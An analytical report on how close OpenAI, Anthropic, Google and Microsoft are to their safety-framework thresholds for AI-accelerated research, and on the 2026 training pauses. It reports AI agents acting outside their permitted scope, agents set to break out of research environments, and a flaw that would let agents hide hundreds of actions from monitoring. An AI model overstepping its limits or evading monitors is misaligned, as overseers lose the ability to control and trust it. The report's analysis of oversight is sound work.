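Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If additional chips and staff account for 4 of the extra points, AI accounts for the other 6 and has raised the pace from 10 to 16, or 1.6 times. If the company instead doubles its original pace for only three months, its models gain 12.5 points over the year, 1.25 times the usual amount.

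By Amdahl's law, if AI made two-thirds of the research process four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would take half as long. In March, Anthropic's research staff reported a median fourfold gain in output, so research could double in speed with people still doing part of the work. OpenAI's fivefold threshold is much harder to reach. AI could reach it, for example, by making nine-tenths of the process nine times as fast.

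Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This is compatible with METR's October estimate that progress had become about 1.9 times as fast, because METR attributed most, but not all, of the gain to AI. If AI caused two-thirds of the increase, it alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. But METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could already have passed the twofold threshold without being able to show it.

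### How near the companies are

Anthropic is very close to its threshold, as it has told investors, so a rule that made it stop there would require an immediate sacrifice. It dropped its automatic pause only months before the pause might have applied, although it has since adopted the 14-day wait, which does require some sacrifice.

OpenAI has reached High, if The Random Archivist is right, but seems far from Critical. Its internal version of Epoch AI's index has been rising by 16.4 points a year. A rough equivalent of the Critical threshold would be 70 points a year, five times the frontier's recent rate of 14. The comparison is rough because the framework uses 2024 as its baseline and the index may not capture everything a new generation of models can do. But 16.4 is far below 70, so the halt doesn't restrict OpenAI for now.

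The other way to reach Critical, a superhuman research scientist, also seems some way off. In the Princeton-based team's test, the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, which is some evidence against full automation. It is much weaker evidence against acceleration, because an agent that chooses research directions poorly can still save a laboratory months of coding.

A large gap may also close quickly if faster research leads to AI that speeds up research further. In Chan and colleagues' growth model, once AI does all the research, progress reaches twice its initial speed after about nine and a half months and five times its initial speed after about 15 months. It reaches ten times its initial speed within another two months. OpenAI's speed test requires a fivefold acceleration to last "several months", so on these numbers research would be moving more than ten times as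 fast by the time OpenAI could confirm that the test had been met. The company would have to rely on its other indicator, the superhuman research scientist, which it has not defined precisely.

These figures use Chan and colleagues' central estimates, which are uncertain, but a threshold meant to catch a runaway process should work if one occurs. OpenAI could improve it by adding a lower level, perhaps at twofold, at which it must stop expanding its use of agents in research until its safeguards are ready.

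Google's progress toward its thresholds is harder to judge. Its acceleration level requires AI to have made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, but the framework gives no figure. Kavukcuoglu has credited self-improving AI with part of Google's recent gains, also without a figure, so Google could reasonably say either that it has reached this level or that it hasn't. If it has, it needs a safety case to keep using its best models to automate research, which could delay work that its executives consider important to staying at the frontier. Its automation level looks more distant, because a model would have to replace any of its capability research teams, including those that mainly decide what to try next.

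Microsoft is probably furthest from its Critical level, because it only recently began catching up with the leading laboratories. Its High level may restrict it much sooner. A model reaches that level if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert, which is what Microsoft and its competitors want their coding agents to do. After applying safeguards, Microsoft must test such a model again "to ensure capabilities are rated low or medium". At the medium level, a model can do a few hours' work but still needs a person to correct complex errors.

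Taken literally, this would prevent Microsoft from selling a coding agent that matched an expert at most tasks. Microsoft may read it less strictly, because the framework also describes the aim as reducing a model's risk, and the company could argue that monitoring makes a highly capable agent safe enough. But under that reading, it could also deploy a model able to automate AI research if its Executive Officers were satisfied with the monitoring.

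## What the companies did when safety problems called for a pause

The last of the six questions is whether a company has kept its rule when that meant giving something up. In 2026, AI agents from several companies acted outside their permitted scope, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

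### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI had already paused some employees' access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. It wrote in July that those employees had seen unwanted behaviour its usual tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

The larger pause began on 20 July. OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code, and stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI reported that it soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could restart. Reinforcement-learning (RL) training on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks. Other research continued, and until 6 August most of the computing power in the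 Astra experiments that OpenAI analysed went to testing safety and security improvements.

On 7 August, when OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, it restricted the model further, allowing work on it to continue only in more secure research environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs there first, and on 18 August many other jobs were still waiting. The company was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it tried smaller ones and looked for more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

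Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September.

OpenAI's safety framework requires a halt in development at the Critical level, but OpenAI never fully stopped developing Astra. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not apply in August, when the evidence was still preliminary, and that it had set out the necessary safeguards by the time it rated the model Critical in September. On that generous reading, OpenAI complied with the rule, which only slowed Astra's development.

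### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again after another incident on 20 September. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools such as code execution or web search. ChatGPT and the service that supplies OpenAI's models to other companies kept running, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the summer's repairs had helped. In August OpenAI had set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. In September the alert came within 15 minutes of the incident, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run, losing whatever it had achieved, and planned a new one with more alignment work.

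The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests "found weaknesses that required repairs" but no easy way for agents to reach the internet without the company's monitors noticing.

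OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but that neither had verified the fixes.

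At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, in October. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI later said it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model.

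According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), people at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping some future frontier models in-house. For OpenAI, this would be the clearest case of giving up something it could have sold, though its researchers could still use the models. Anthropic said that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risks.

### Where the computing power went

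OpenAI has published figures on the effects of its August restrictions. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI did not give the size of the two groups in its text, but these percentages are enough to work it out. Let A be the computing power that Astra-class models used before the restriction, and B the amount that all other models used. The other models gained 0.172 × B. Astra-class models lost 0.592 × A, and the gain was 85% of that loss:

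0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B was therefore about 2.9 times as large as A, which means that Astra-class work had made up about a quarter of the total. If the total before the restriction was 100 units, the change looked like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

OpenAI cut its work on Astra by more than half, but the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats these figures as a test of how much such a restriction can achieve, even when the company imposing it wants it to work.

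The figures cover one week and only the RL work that OpenAI analysed. The 59.2% was also in addition to the July cuts and followed weeks in which most Astra experiments had been safety tests, so we can't tell how much of the displaced work was meant to make models more capable. An hour of computing spent on a weaker model probably advances the frontier less than an hour spent on Astra. The restriction may have slowed Astra considerably even though the chips remained in use.

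Still, a limit on one model is much weaker than a limit on research. Researchers often test ideas on smaller models before using them on larger ones. A team that loses access to Astra could find a better training method on an older model, then apply it to Astra once the restriction ends.

The July shutdown had a different effect because it removed a service that many training runs shared. RL computing fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new rules. A company that wanted to slow research as a whole would need a measure more like the shutdown, such as a cap on total computing power for capability research or a requirement that any computing power freed by a restriction go to safety work.

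### Anthropic's pauses

In the summer, after a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs turned up three incidents, Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and paused some of its riskier RL training environments for several weeks. According to Qianlong, it froze the settings of some environments, stopped non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. Its public products continued to operate normally.

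Anthropic also delayed its next model, this time without an incident prompting it. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January because, Amodei wrote, it wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

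Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had not stopped smaller experiments during the delay and that these would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This resembles what happened at OpenAI in August, but Anthropic also reassigned staff. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to alignment, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not published figures showing where its computing power went.

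The delay is due to end in January, but Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. This is stricter than a delay with a fixed end, though Anthropic alone decides whether the progress is enough.

Anthropic has also held back finished models. In October Amodei said that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. Anthropic's own researchers had access during that time, and in March they estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold.

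In the autumn, Anthropic paused the general release of some newer models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect attempted misuse. Global News reports that it also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The internal delay matters more for automated research because it keeps a new model away from at least some of the people and agents who could use it to build the next one.

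Anthropic had dropped its automatic pause in February, so this shows that the company will sometimes pause without a rule requiring it to. That counts in its favour, but outsiders cannot predict from it when Anthropic would pause again.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI

Neither Google DeepMind nor Microsoft AI appears to have announced a comparable pause in 2026. Google released its Gemini 4 models in the autumn, and Microsoft also kept releasing models. Microsoft AI consulted the public on its code of conduct and Hassabis proposed a standards body, but neither step stopped any work.

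This does not prove that the two companies are less careful, because they may have had no incident serious enough to require a pause, or they may have stopped something without saying so. Disclosing problems also attracts more scrutiny than keeping quiet. The answer to the sixth question is "not yet" for both companies. Neither has visibly given up a launch or a training run because of Kavukcuoglu's promise to keep human supervision or Suleyman's promise to stop until he can prove safety.

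### Did anyone stop automating research?

No company gave up using AI to do AI research. OpenAI came closest in September, when for 11 days its researchers could not use its most capable models with the tools that make a coding agent useful in a laboratory. The pause did not cover older models. It was nearly as long as Anthropic's new 14-day wait, and broader in that it also stopped training and evaluation. But OpenAI paused to contain its agents, and it brought them back once it had repaired its research environments.

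The use of agents grew quickly before and after the pause. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents roughly quadrupled between mid-August, when many Astra jobs were still on hold, and October. At Anthropic, Claude was leading about a quarter of research and development in August, the month the company said it had paused some training environments.

OpenAI used its AI agents to test the defences that had to improve before training could restart, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. This is a sensible use of agents that are good at finding flaws, but it means that containing AI will depend more on AI.

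OpenAI did not change its goal either. The September post describing its pause also reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days, about 4% of the time from July 2026 to March 2028, so they gave OpenAI little reason to change the date. Kahn quotes Pachocki as writing that the core challenge of automating research is "not 'getting there'" but keeping people part of the process. Someone who believes this would naturally see a pause as a way to reach the goal more safely.

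Which stage of training a company pauses may soon matter more. Exame reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. But he thinks AI could help find improvements to pretraining as early as 2027. OpenAI described its pauses mostly in terms of RL and tool use, which pretraining does not normally involve. If AI starts to speed up pretraining, a similar pause could leave an important part of the loop running.

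Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only one of these measures aimed specifically at AI improving AI. Anthropic also postponed an internal deployment, which could have had a similar effect, but a company can delay deployment for ordinary security reasons and then give the model to every researcher at once.

### Restraint or repair

The companies present their pauses as evidence of restraint. OpenAI wrote in November that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". The claim is credible, because OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its best models and abandoned a training run. Its stronger monitoring also takes computing power it could otherwise use to train or sell models. Yicai notes that OpenAI slowed down in August while investors were disappointed with its growth. Revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

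OpenAI's two pauses could be called repairs, because both followed incidents and ended when the company judged its systems secure enough. OpenAI wrote in a newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that "The point is not to stop progress". Pausing to fix a fault is responsible, but it isn't evidence that a company plans to slow its development of AI.

Some sceptics doubt that the pauses were about safety. Yicai quotes online commenters who suspected marketing, or feared that laboratories would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was really about safety. Tech Trenches raises a similar problem with Anthropic's six-week delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin.

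Tech Trenches also found an earlier account of the delay in Anthropic's share offering filing of 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. A month later Amodei presented the same delay to the public as an example of responsible pacing. Tech Trenches concedes that the filing weakens the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. METR could also check the dates if Anthropic showed it the training schedule during the outside assessment it agreed to in October.

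It is less clear whether the delay hurt Anthropic. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares rose about 10% on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The delay may hurt Anthropic later if its next model comes out after a rival's.

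The two descriptions can both be right. OpenAI showed restraint by stopping training when it could have tried to repair its systems while training continued, and this supports its promise to slow or stop when it cannot safeguard a system. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI had a known problem and a reasonable prospect of fixing it. They are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were dangerous and nobody knew how to fix it, which is when a promise to keep people in charge would matter most.

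Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of restraint because it came without an incident. But thezvi observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances can leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see from outside. One six-week delay is not enough to tell which pattern will last.

Another pause, in September, had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A shortage like this helps explain why computing power moved so quickly to other models in August, since a company short of chips will rarely leave them idle.

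### "Pacing the Frontier" and slowing down together

Many people inside the companies wanted more than pauses by individual laboratories. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help the world pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief (2026) lists headlines reporting that leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it and that both companies had endorsed it. The headlines do not mention Google or Microsoft endorsing it. Days earlier, Microsoft had helped lead a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI joined that letter, but Anthropic did not.

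The coverage describes a request for tools to pace AI as a whole and for an international effort to manage its risks, but it mentions no separate rule for automated AI research. Any serious attempt to control the pace would still have to deal with that research, because OpenAI's August figures show how easily a laboratory can move its work when a rule covers only one model.

OpenAI soon adopted the letter's language. In August it described its own pause as "pacing model development", and Pachocki told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries". Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was open to a voluntary pause alongside its rivals. Amodei published his own call to slow down the next day. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to pass a common level of capability until they could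 monitor their models better.

A promise to slow down only if others do counts as timing under the definitions used here. It rules nothing out as long as one important rival refuses, and if every rival agrees, the companies still move towards the same end point, only more slowly. Tech Trenches calls Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one company will always refuse.

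That underrates what such a promise can do. Suppose two laboratories would each prefer a joint slowdown but fear losing their lead if they slow down alone. If each promises to slow down when the other does, and each can check on the other, both can slow down without falling behind, which neither could do if both had refused. Adding more laboratories makes this harder, because one that refuses or cheats can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is the problem verification would have to solve.

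Pachocki's proposed ceiling would also turn timing into a conditional limit if the laboratories agreed to it, because no laboratory could pass the ceiling until it had met an agreed standard of monitoring, however long that took. But he announced no agreement in his essay, which did not bind OpenAI in the meantime. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI went further in tone, saying that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. That position doesn't depend on what rivals do, but OpenAI has not said what evidence would show that control was about to be lost.

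The pauses also weaken the argument that a company can slow down only if its rivals do too. OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days without waiting for a rival, and Anthropic put off pretraining for at least six weeks. Both remained among the leaders. A year-long halt would be a much greater sacrifice, and the companies may be right that they could not do it alone. But these pauses suggest that they don't need to wait for others before taking shorter measures, such as keeping a new model out of capability research until outsiders have tested it.
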